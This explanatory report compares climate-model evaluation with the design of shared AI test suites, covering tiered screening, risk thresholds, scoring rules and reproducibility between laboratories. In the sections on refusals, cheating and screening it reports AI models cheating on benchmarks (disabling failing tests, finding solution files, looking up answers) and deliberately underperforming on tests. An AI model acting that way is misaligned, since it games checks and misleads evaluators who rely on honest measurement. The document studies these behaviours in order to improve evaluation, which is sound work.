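The first sum adds up the distances between the runs and the observation. The second adds up the distances between the runs themselves, counting each pair twice. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three runs give warming of 1, 2 and 4, and the observed value is 3. The runs miss by 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.33. The distances between the runs are 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 6, or 12 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 gives 1, so the fair CRPS is 1.33 − 1 = 0.33. If all three runs had given 2, the average miss would have fallen to 1, but the score would have risen to 1, which is worse, because identical runs show no uncertainty and leave no spread to subtract.

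The word "fair" refers to the M(M − 1). The ordinary score has M² instead, which would give 0.67 in this example and penalise developers who can produce only a few runs.

A single observation is not enough to compare two models. If the observation is 3, a model whose runs give 1, 3 and 5 scores exactly 0, and so does a model whose runs give 2, 3 and 4, although the first model's runs imply more uncertainty about the outcome. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore average the score over many time steps or locations, and treat differences smaller than the margin of error as ties. The overall warming since 2015 is one number, so they use it to flag models that are inconsistent with the observations, but not to rank them.

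They then convert each score into a skill score,

S = 1 − (model's score / reference score)

where the reference is the median CMIP6 model. A model that scores 0.33 where the median model scores 0.67 has a skill of about 0.5. Zero means no better than the median, and 1 is perfect. On global temperature, the 24 models range from −2.6 to +0.7. On global rainfall they barely differ, partly because observed rainfall varies more from year to year than the simulations do.

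The models' ranking also depends on how the score treats a constant error. The main score measures changes from each model's own past average, so a model that is always a degree too warm is not penalized. NorESM2-LM does best on this score. A second score counts such errors, and NorESM2-MM and CESM2 rank highest on it. ClimateBench therefore reports a separate result for each variable and has no overall ranking.

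There is some evidence that data from the withheld decade can help predict warming by 2050. Watson-Parris and colleagues treated one climate model's simulation as if it were the real world and fitted a much simpler model to it. With data up to 2014, the simple model's estimates of warming by 2050 were spread over almost one kelvin. Adding data from 2015–2025 roughly halved the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 30%. This was an idealised test of global temperature alone. The researchers say it is still a hypothesis that models with good Tier II scores will also be more accurate about 2050.

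A model can reproduce the recent past for the wrong reasons, so Tier III tests it on climates well outside that range. The required test is the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the world was 5–7 K colder and the air held far less carbon dioxide. Scientists check the results against pollen records and chemical traces of past sea temperatures. A model that reacts too strongly to carbon dioxide will make the ice age too cold.

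The other part of Tier III is the perfect-model experiment, meant mainly for AI models. The developer trains the AI model on a conventional model's simulation of the historical period. The AI model then has to predict the conventional model's simulated future, which the developer has not used in training. The experiment is called "perfect" because it treats the conventional model as if it were perfect, using its simulated future as the truth. The evaluator can therefore check the AI model's entire prediction, which isn't possible for the real 2050.

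An AI model might succeed by luck if the future it has to predict looks much like the past. ClimateBench therefore supplies data from three conventional models that respond very differently to carbon dioxide, eventually warming by about 5.2, 3.6 and 2.3 K if it doubles. Only the first, CESM2, is compulsory, which is sensible because its future differs most from the training data. But a developer who uses only CESM2 loses most of the protection against luck. Success on all three would show that the AI model can learn how simulated climates respond, but not whether any of them responds like the Earth.

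### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Much of the way climate scientists organise these comparisons would work for language models. AIMIP fixed the training period, the inputs and the number of runs before anybody produced a result, whereas the developers who reported SWE-bench Verified scores chose their own tasks, tools and averaging methods. If developers put every answer their models gave in a test into a common archive, in one format, outsiders could recalculate the scores without access to the models. Coding benchmarks could also follow ClimateBench, which labels every score as coming from withheld data or from years that a model may have trained on, and separately lists entries that break the rules.

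Climate scientists can reject a model that violates energy conservation without knowing anything about the future, but no comparable law governs language models. A language model that gives wrong answers in chemistry breaks no rule that an evaluator could check independently of the answers. Any entry requirement for a general suite would therefore have to rest on people's judgement about what a model must be able to do or must not do.

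General-purpose models also have no common output variables. A temperature in kelvin means the same thing whichever climate model produced it, but language models produce text, code and actions, which evaluators must turn into measurements before comparing models. That step introduces errors, as the faulty SWE-bench tests did.

The observed record is the part of climate model comparison that is hardest to replace when testing AI models. Thermometers and satellites collect new data every year whether or not anyone is planning a test, and no developer can influence the readings. There is no similar record of how often a coding assistant deletes a failing test when nobody is checking, or of how much a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon. Researchers can partly work around this by adapting the perfect-model experiment, planting a known behaviour in a language model and checking whether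 a test detects it.

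## How should the tests be divided into tiers?

ClimateBench's first tier is an entry requirement, and a model that fails it gets no score. A suite for general-purpose models could also sort its tests by cost and depth, or by what happens after a given result. Most real schemes mix these principles, each of which has weaknesses.

### Tiers by prerequisite

An entry requirement is useful when later scores would mean little without it. Suppose a model has to repair software through a command line, but the harness garbles its commands. The model will score zero on every task, however well it can program. A few trivial tasks, such as opening a file and printing the first line, would reveal the problem before anyone ran the full test.

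The pass mark is harder to choose when the requirement concerns the model itself. When Watson-Parris and colleagues ran ClimateBench's entry tests on existing climate models, many models failed some of the tests. The researchers attribute many of the failures to known defects, for example in how strongly air pollution cools the simulated climate. In other cases they can't yet tell whether the model is wrong or the limit is too tight. They deliberately made one limit loose so that it would catch only structurally broken models. A model passes this test if its eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is between 1 and 7 K, although the UN climate panel's very likely range is 2 to 5 K.

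In safety testing, a prerequisite based on ability can hide a dangerous capability. If a suite skipped the exploit-writing test for every model that failed a quiz on computer networks, it might skip a model trained mainly on code that would have scored alarmingly high. Readers could mistake the missing score for a clean result. Prerequisites are safer when they only check that the test itself works.

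### Tiers by cost and depth

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) piloted tiers of this kind when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the plan. Tier 1 consists of automated tests across many areas, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggest a relevant rise in capability over earlier models, Tier 2 adds one to two weeks of manual work, in which evaluators tune the elicitation to the model, develop new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some experts. A large jump in capability or a worrying result leads to Tier 3, which takes several weeks and can include studies with human participants. AISI called the plan a work in progress and gave no financial costs.

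This arrangement suits evaluators who have little time before a release, but it makes the decision to look further depend on the least reliable tests. AISI warned that its Tier 1 tests had low accuracy and might not show a model's most advanced abilities. The International Network also sees a risk that evaluators who automate their scoring will drift towards testing whatever a machine can score. For instance, a program can easily check whether an agent has found a secret string hidden on a target computer, but not whether a real company's security staff would have noticed the break-in.

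Deeper tests also have gaps. AISI's experts covered fewer areas than the automated tests and usually tried each scenario only once. The tiers also depend on each other. According to AISI, studies with human participants help establish what level of capability is worrying, and evaluators can then track that level with cheaper tests. Suite designers therefore need some Tier 3 results before they can set a sensible threshold for Tier 1.

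### Tiers by consequence

A tier can also be defined by what a developer must do once a model reaches it. Developers' risk thresholds already work this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

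The framework also divides tests into tiers by cost. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate a possible High or Critical capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached that level, has not reached it, or needs a "deep dive", which can include expert testing, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

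OpenAI applied these rules to its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which was enough to trigger stricter rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and promised to revise the framework.

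OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model its final rating of Critical, the top level, on 1 September, based on evidence from several tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was worried about contamination and built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The top rating therefore didn't rule out a release, but it did affect who got access. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

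Such tiers are useful because a developer has to decide how it will respond to a result before seeing it. But the framework leaves much to judgement. The advisory group weighs all the available evidence, so another company could choose a different level based on the same scores. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the second version as clearly better than the first, but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards, so the same test result could have different consequences in different years. To relax them, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully.

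The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its decisions. A review on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that these levels helped people think about how capable different models were. This is a good objection for a suite meant to compare models, because two models below High look the same under the new version even if one is much closer to that level.

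In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers should cross only after showing they have sufficient safeguards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (a token), alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. But developers split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions, so it gets a higher perplexity even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well.

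InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Developers would need a better common measure than these values to share tiers based on consequence.

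### An illustrative cyber suite

The following suite is invented, including its thresholds and costs. It combines tiers by cost with a consequence at the end.

| | Tier 1: short tasks | Tier 2: agent tasks | Tier 3: people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 problems, 50 in each of four skills: finding flaws, writing exploits, attacking networks, analysing unfamiliar programs | 20 long tasks, such as taking over a simulated company network | Experts use the model against hardened software; 200 novices attempt simulated attacks, half of them with the model |
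| Score | Share solved in each skill, averaged over five runs | Share solved at least once in ten attempts, plus steps completed | Working exploits confirmed by experts; novices' success rate with the model minus their rate without it |
| Who can run it | Anyone with the shared code and access to the model | Evaluators with isolated computers and cyber specialists | A government institute or specialist firm with secure facilities |
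| Rough cost | $2,000 and a few days | $40,000 and two weeks | $400,000 and two months |
| Rule for moving on | 30% in any one skill | Three tasks solved | None; an exploit for an unknown flaw, or a gain of 20 points for novices, leads to restricted release |

Suppose a model solves 12% of the Tier 1 problems in finding flaws, 34% in writing exploits, 15% in attacking networks and 18% in analysing programs. Its average is about 20%, but its 34% in writing exploits is enough to send it to Tier 2. The rule applies to each skill separately because AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence that the model would score low in the others.

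A capable model with good safeguards could score below 30% on Tier 1 because it refuses tasks. If a model refuses more than a few tasks, the evaluator should ask for a version without safeguards or send the model on to Tier 2 whatever its score.

Tier 2 uses the pass@k rule with ten attempts, since an attacker can usually try again. The number of steps completed also matters, and AISI recommends partial credit because it shows how close a model is to a threshold it hasn't crossed. If a model solves two tasks and completes five of the six steps in four others, it stops at Tier 2, but its developer should expect the next version to go further.

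Tier 3 needs many novices because success rates in small groups vary a lot by chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 percentage points, so a 20-point gain would be hard to attribute to chance. With 20 in each group, the standard error could be as high as 16 points.

Most of the savings come from the models that stop early. Running all three tiers on 50 models would cost $22.1 million. If only ten models reach Tier 2 and three reach Tier 3, the total is $1.7 million, with $100,000 spent on Tier 1, $400,000 on Tier 2 and $1.2 million on Tier 3.

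### What screening misses

The savings have a price. Take 100 dangerous models, meaning models that Tier 3 would flag if somebody ran it on all of them. If Tier 1 catches 90% of them and Tier 2 catches 95% of those passed to it, the two together catch

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

On average, ten of the 100 models stop at Tier 1 and 4.5 stop at Tier 2, all with a reassuring result. Adding another tier to the sequence can't catch them, because a model that stops at one tier never takes the tests in the next.

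Multiplying the two rates is correct only if Tier 2 catches 95% of the dangerous models that Tier 1 passes on to it. If evaluators instead measured the 95% on dangerous models in general, the calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. The suite catches 90% if the five models that Tier 2 would miss are all among the ten that Tier 1 misses, and 85% if the two tests miss entirely different models, so the error from assuming independence is small here.

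The error can be larger when the designers move a threshold. Suppose they lower the Tier 1 pass mark so that it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous models. If Tier 2 caught 95% of those, the total would rise to 94%. But the nine additional models are the ones whose abilities showed least in Tier 1, and they may be hard to spot in Tier 2 as well. If Tier 2 catches only half of these nine, the total is 90%.

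Whether the tests' mistakes are independent matters much more if evaluators run both tests on every model and act when either one gives a positive result. If one test misses 10% of dangerous models and the other misses 5%, the two together miss 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) when their mistakes are independent, but 5% when they overlap completely. Some overlap is likely when both tests use the same weak harness, or when a model deliberately underperforms on both.

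Real catch rates are hard to measure. AISI listed where cheap tests fail to predict the results of expensive ones as an open scientific problem. Finding out requires running expensive tests on models that the cheap ones have cleared. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may close a case when the automated scores stay below their thresholds, but OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. A shared suite could check its cheap tests by sending a random one in ten cleared models to the next tier. The estimates would stay rough for years because there are so few dangerous models. If Tier 1 catches nine of the first ten dangerous models, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

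### A profile or one overall score?

The cyber suite reports four skills separately in Tier 1, but many readers will want to know which model is more capable overall. The answer can depend on the weights, as in this made-up example with three of the skills:

| | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Attacking networks | Equal weights | Exploits count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 | **60.0** | 55.0 |
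| Model B | 60 | 70 | 40 | 56.7 | **60.0** |

Model A leads if all three skills count equally, and Model B leads if writing exploits counts double. If exploits get a weight of w and the other two skills share the rest equally, A scores 70 − 30w and B scores 50 + 20w, so the lead changes at w = 0.4. Under equal weighting w is 0.33, so a modest change of opinion about how much exploits matter can reverse the ranking.

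Weighting the tests equally is also a choice, and ten points on an easy test may represent much less skill than ten on a hard one. A profile can still support an overall comparison when one model scores higher than another on every diagnostic, because that model leads under any set of positive weights.

Pooling results across variables into a single score would give more data per model, which helps when observations are scarce. Watson-Parris and colleagues acknowledge this statistical advantage but still chose to keep the results separate.

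For a safety decision, a rule based on the separate scores is usually better than an average. If one strong skill is enough to do damage, the highest score matters, which is 80 for Model A and 70 for Model B. If an attacker needs all three skills from the model, the lowest score may matter more, which is 40 for both models. The designers therefore have to work out how an attack would happen before choosing the rule.

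### A common core and optional tests

Any fixed set of tests may become the only set that developers run. A company three weeks from a launch has little reason to look for dangers outside the standard tests, especially if passing them lets it call the model safe. A suite might then make results easier to compare but leave the public less informed about the risks it doesn't cover.

ClimateBench offers a partial answer by dividing its tests into required and "extended" ones. The test of how well a model reproduces the daily cycle of rainfall is extended because it needs output every three hours, which some models don't produce. Its result appears on the scorecard beside the required ones, but a model can be entered without it. The cyber suite could work the same way, with the 200 short problems required and attacks on industrial control systems optional.

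However, optional tests make selective reporting easy. A developer could run ten and publish the three with the most reassuring results. AISI writes down its methods and the form its results will take before it starts work on a model. Developers could similarly preregister their optional tests and publish every result, or at least state which results they are withholding because the details would help attackers.

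The core should not copy one company's priorities. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A shared suite built on OpenAI's list would have lost its persuasion tests at the same time. ClimateBench changes its entry limits only in a new version, with published reasons, and a general suite could add or remove core tests the same way.

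## What must be specified and shared for two laboratories to get the same number?

A calculation specification has to state in advance the many small choices involved in running a test. Laboratories also have to share code and detailed results so they can find the causes of any remaining differences.

### What the specification has to fix

The table lists the choices that can move a score on an automated test such as SWE-bench Verified.

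| Item | What the rules should state | Why it moves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and host | Hosts may run the same model with different limits or precision |
| Task version | Version number and the task files | Corrected tasks can accept different answers |
| Exclusions | Which tasks to leave out, for every model | The score has a different denominator |
| Prompts | Full text, with any worked examples | Clearer instructions and examples can raise the score |
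| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | They control how varied the model's outputs are |
| Tools | What the model can run, read and search | A model that can run its own code can find its mistakes |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money | A low limit can stop a model just before it succeeds |
| Attempts | Number, and the rule for combining them | One success in ten is easier than ten in ten |
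| Scorer | Code version, or the version and prompt of a model that acts as judge | A strict scorer may reject a right answer in an odd format |
| Refusals, crashes, cheating | How to count each of them | Each can be a failure, a success or a missing result |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network (NAAIMES), notes that companies hosting the same model can differ in how much text they let it process at once and in quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A mistake in the template that formats messages for the model can also weaken its performance, and such faults are hard to spot in an average score.

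A rule that fixes only the temperature leaves other sampling settings free to differ. Two of these are top_k, which limits the model's choice of next token to the k most likely ones, and top_p, which limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two anonymous models at the same temperatures. Model E's average score on a set of hacking tasks fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature and the highest, while Model F was much less sensitive. The researchers suspect that the other settings caused this difference, because Model F ran with a top_p of 0.95 and a top_k of 64, and Model E had neither restriction. (Their list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results point to Model E as the more sensitive one.)

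An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the score goes up, and then reports that score, has fitted the prompt to the test. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompt and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. For a model that solves about 75% of them, the standard error would rise from 1.9 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. Two laboratories that split the tasks differently would also be scoring their models on different tasks. A shared suite should therefore come with a published split or separate tasks for tuning.

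### What existing guidance covers

NIST published its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It does not seem to be final yet. The International Network's guidance, which builds on it, still linked to the initial draft in July.

The draft leaves many of the settings in the table to the evaluator, including the number of repeated attempts, which it treats as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and found that an agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. An average score doesn't show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time, and a customer can work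 around consistent failures much more easily.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should state, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If another model did the scoring, the developer should say whether anyone compared its judgements with those of people or other automated scorers.

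An example in the STREAM paper shows why the task version belongs on the list. For its model o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a model can earn points on multiple-choice questions by guessing, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable, even though both are called ProtocolQA.

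A public specification for testing dangerous capabilities is limited in what it can contain because some details could help an attacker. The STREAM researchers suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the model's report. Several developers already share many details with such bodies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

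### Tasks that never ran

Suppose a model solves 375 of 500 tasks, but 23 of the tasks never ran because of a fault in the laboratory's computers. If the laboratory counts the 23 as failures, the score is 375/500, or 75.0%. If it drops them, the score is 375/477, or 78.6%. A rival model that solved 380 tasks in a complete run scores 76.0%, so which model is ahead depends on how the laboratory counts the missing tasks.

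Neither rule is right in every case. Counting the tasks as failures lowers the model's score because of the laboratory's fault. Dropping them may inflate the score if the hardest tasks are the most likely to crash. A sensible rule would require the laboratory to repair the fault and run the tasks again. If the tasks still cannot run, the laboratory should publish the range of possible scores, from 75.0% if the model would have failed all 23 to 79.6% if it would have solved them all. Comparisons between models should use only the tasks that ran for every model.

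It is harder to decide how to handle a flawed task that still runs. Seah and colleagues found several in InterCode, a benchmark in which the model solves hacking puzzles to find hidden text. One task referred to the file `encrypt.py` as `encrypt.txt`, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required an internet file that the test environment could not reach. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts, though the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser.

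They then searched the records of all failed attempts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". These turned up in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one set of InterCode runs, Model E had succeeded in about 67.5% of attempts and Model F in 56.5%. Dropping the flagged failures would raise these scores to roughly 70.5% and 68.4%, and a lead of 11 points would shrink to two. (The calculation is rough, because the success rates and the error search come from runs at different temperatures.)

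However, that correction would be too generous to Model F. Seah and colleagues point out that the models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways. If Model E ran into the same faults and got past them, those attempts still count as successes in its score, while Model F's failures are removed. A fairer rule would drop a faulty task for both models, whatever the outcome. The evaluators should also decide which tasks are faulty without knowing how dropping them would affect the ranking.

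### Refusals, crashes and cheating

Laboratories should report the number of refusals alongside the score on a capability test. They also need a rule for handling crashes according to their cause. A model that crashes the test by filling the disk with useless files has failed the task, but if the laboratory's server lost power, the attempt should start again.

Cheating is more complicated to score. Examples in NAAIMES include looking up the benchmark's answers online, disabling a failing test, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 300 of 500 attempts, fails honestly in 100, and passes by cheating in the other 100. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 80% if they count as successes.

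The effect can be much larger on other scales. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The estimates differ so much because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and reports where the curve crosses 50%. For a very capable model, that point depends heavily on the longest tasks, so changing the scores on a few of them can move it a long way.

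How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without it, while counting it as success overstates the ability if the shortcut exists only in the test. A suite could publish the score under each rule and separately report the rate of cheating as a measure of the model's propensity to cheat.

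The rules must also specify who or what decides whether an attempt was cheating. Evaluators usually need a language model to search thousands of long records, and two laboratories that use different search prompts will flag different attempts. The specification should therefore include the model, its prompt, and a check of its results against a sample that people have read.

### Attempts and the pass@k formula

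Laboratories don't know a model's true success rate on a task, so they have to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from a limited number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The score for the benchmark is the average over all tasks.

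For example, suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts and the specification asks for pass@5. One laboratory might calculate that 21 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten contain only failures, which gives an estimate of 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Another might put the observed success rate of 30% into the formula for a known rate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, and get 83.2%. Both would call their result pass@5, although they used the same ten attempts. The first method is right on average over many repetitions, while the second tends to give too low a figure.

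The order of calculation also matters, because pass@3 should be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while another solves every task in half of its attempts. Both average 50%, but their pass@3 scores are 50% and 87.5%. A laboratory that applied the formula to the overall average would give both models 87.5%. Models often succeed in some attempts at a task and fail in others. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, each model made ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the tasks, and Model E on 39.

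The researchers used the same data to help choose a token budget. They recorded how many tokens each attempt used and recalculated the scores for lower limits, counting only successes achieved within each limit. Model F solved over half of the InterCode tasks with 125,000 tokens. Raising the actual limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Model E exhausted its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks, but used much of it repeating itself.

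UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, suggests testing a comparable model first to find the point where extra tokens stop helping. It also warns that more capable models may make better use of a larger token budget. A suite's maintainers would have to repeat this check as models improve and issue a new version of the specification whenever they raised the budget.

### How uncertain is the number?

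Two laboratories that follow all these rules will still get slightly different scores by chance. To tell chance from a mistake, they have to know whether their margins of error are for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

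The two have different standard errors. Take n tasks with K attempts at each. Let W be the variance between attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks, and let B be the variance of the model's success rate from one task to another. Then

standard error on these tasks = √(W / nK)

standard error on all such tasks = √((B + W/K) / n)

Suppose a model always solves 350 of 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves the other 50 half of the time. Its expected score is 75%, with W = 0.025 and B = 0.1625. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

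| | One attempt per task | Five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All such tasks | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Extra attempts make the score on these tasks much more precise but hardly help with the wider claim, which would need more tasks. The second row assumes that the 500 tasks are a random sample.

Laboratories checking each other's results should use the first row, because both ran the same tasks. If each makes one attempt per task, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 0.7, or about one point, so a three-point gap is good evidence that they did something differently. If they used the common formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.9 points for each score, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and they would dismiss the same gap as chance.

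Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a right answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Because the method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, results from every AI model help to show which questions are hard.

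The researchers applied the method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). When its assumptions held, the method gave scores close to the simple averages but with narrower margins of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark questions but not on similar questions overall.

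The analysis can also show whether a benchmark needs more questions or more attempts at each question. A group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the tables, the models tended to get the same question right or wrong every time but did much better on some questions than on others, so additional questions would be more useful. They were less consistent on each fallacy question, so additional attempts would be more useful there.

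The narrower margins depend on the statistical model's assumptions, which may not hold, and another laboratory could choose a different model and report different margins for the same answers. The specification should name the method, and laboratories should also publish the simple average.

Comparing two AI models on the same tasks allows a more precise method, the paired difference. Suppose Model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and Model B solves 385, a lead of three points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But both models solved 370 of the tasks and both failed 85. Only A solved 30, and only B solved 15. The standard error of the paired difference is

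√((30 + 15)/500 − 0.03²) / √500 = 0.013

or 1.3 points. The lead is now more than twice the standard error.

This calculation needs the result for each task, so the two averages are not enough. Researchers at Princeton University note that the NIST draft recommends considering the release of results for individual test items, and they want it to cover variation between runs too. For dangerous capabilities, a laboratory could publish a pass or fail for each numbered task and keep the tasks themselves secret.

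### Shared code and a shared format

Two laboratories can follow the same written rules and still use different programs. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that more than two dozen software packages run models on benchmarks and score the results. Three widely used ones are HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect.

In 2023, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They traced the conflict to differences in the evaluation software.

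Programs can score the same multiple-choice question in different ways and all report the result as accuracy. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives the letter B a probability of 20%, the other three letters less than 10% each, and the word "The" 30%. A program that compares only the four letters marks the model right. One that takes the most likely next token gets "The" and marks the model wrong. A third might compare the probabilities of the full answers, which could penalise B simply for being a long sentence.

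If every laboratory uses the same package, such differences disappear, but a mistake in the package affects all of their results. Maintaining two independent programs and comparing their results would reveal some of these mistakes. For agents, the package may also include the harness. Whether developers should be free to replace it is a separate dispute.

Every Eval Ever, the shared repository behind the Evaluation Cards audit, lets laboratories keep their own software but gives them a common format for the results. Each record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. Contributors can also add the model's answer to every question. Conversion tools translate the output of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format.

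A common format can make it easier to find why two scores disagree, though it can't make them agree. According to IBM Research, the project's team reran models on HELM's tasks and converted the new and the official results to that format. Most of the results matched, and the team traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. But contributors may leave fields blank, because the team would rather have an incomplete record than none. A suite for comparing models would have to reject any score submitted without its settings.

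### Do laboratories with the same code agree?

In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run it.

The best evidence on reproducibility comes from government institutes. In late 2024, those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B. They used two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the International Network was then called, published these results for two of the tests:

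| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first results were more than five points apart. The teams exchanged code, read each other's records, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 6.3 points higher.

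The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. The margins in the table appear to be standard errors that treat the questions as a sample from a larger set, so they overstate the role of chance when two laboratories run the same questions. Part of the gap may come from the prompts.

The teams deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0 to see how much the prompt affected the score. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason first, while the others gave it basic instructions. The score is F1, which combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The American result was more than nine points above the British one, a larger lead than many developers claim over a rival.

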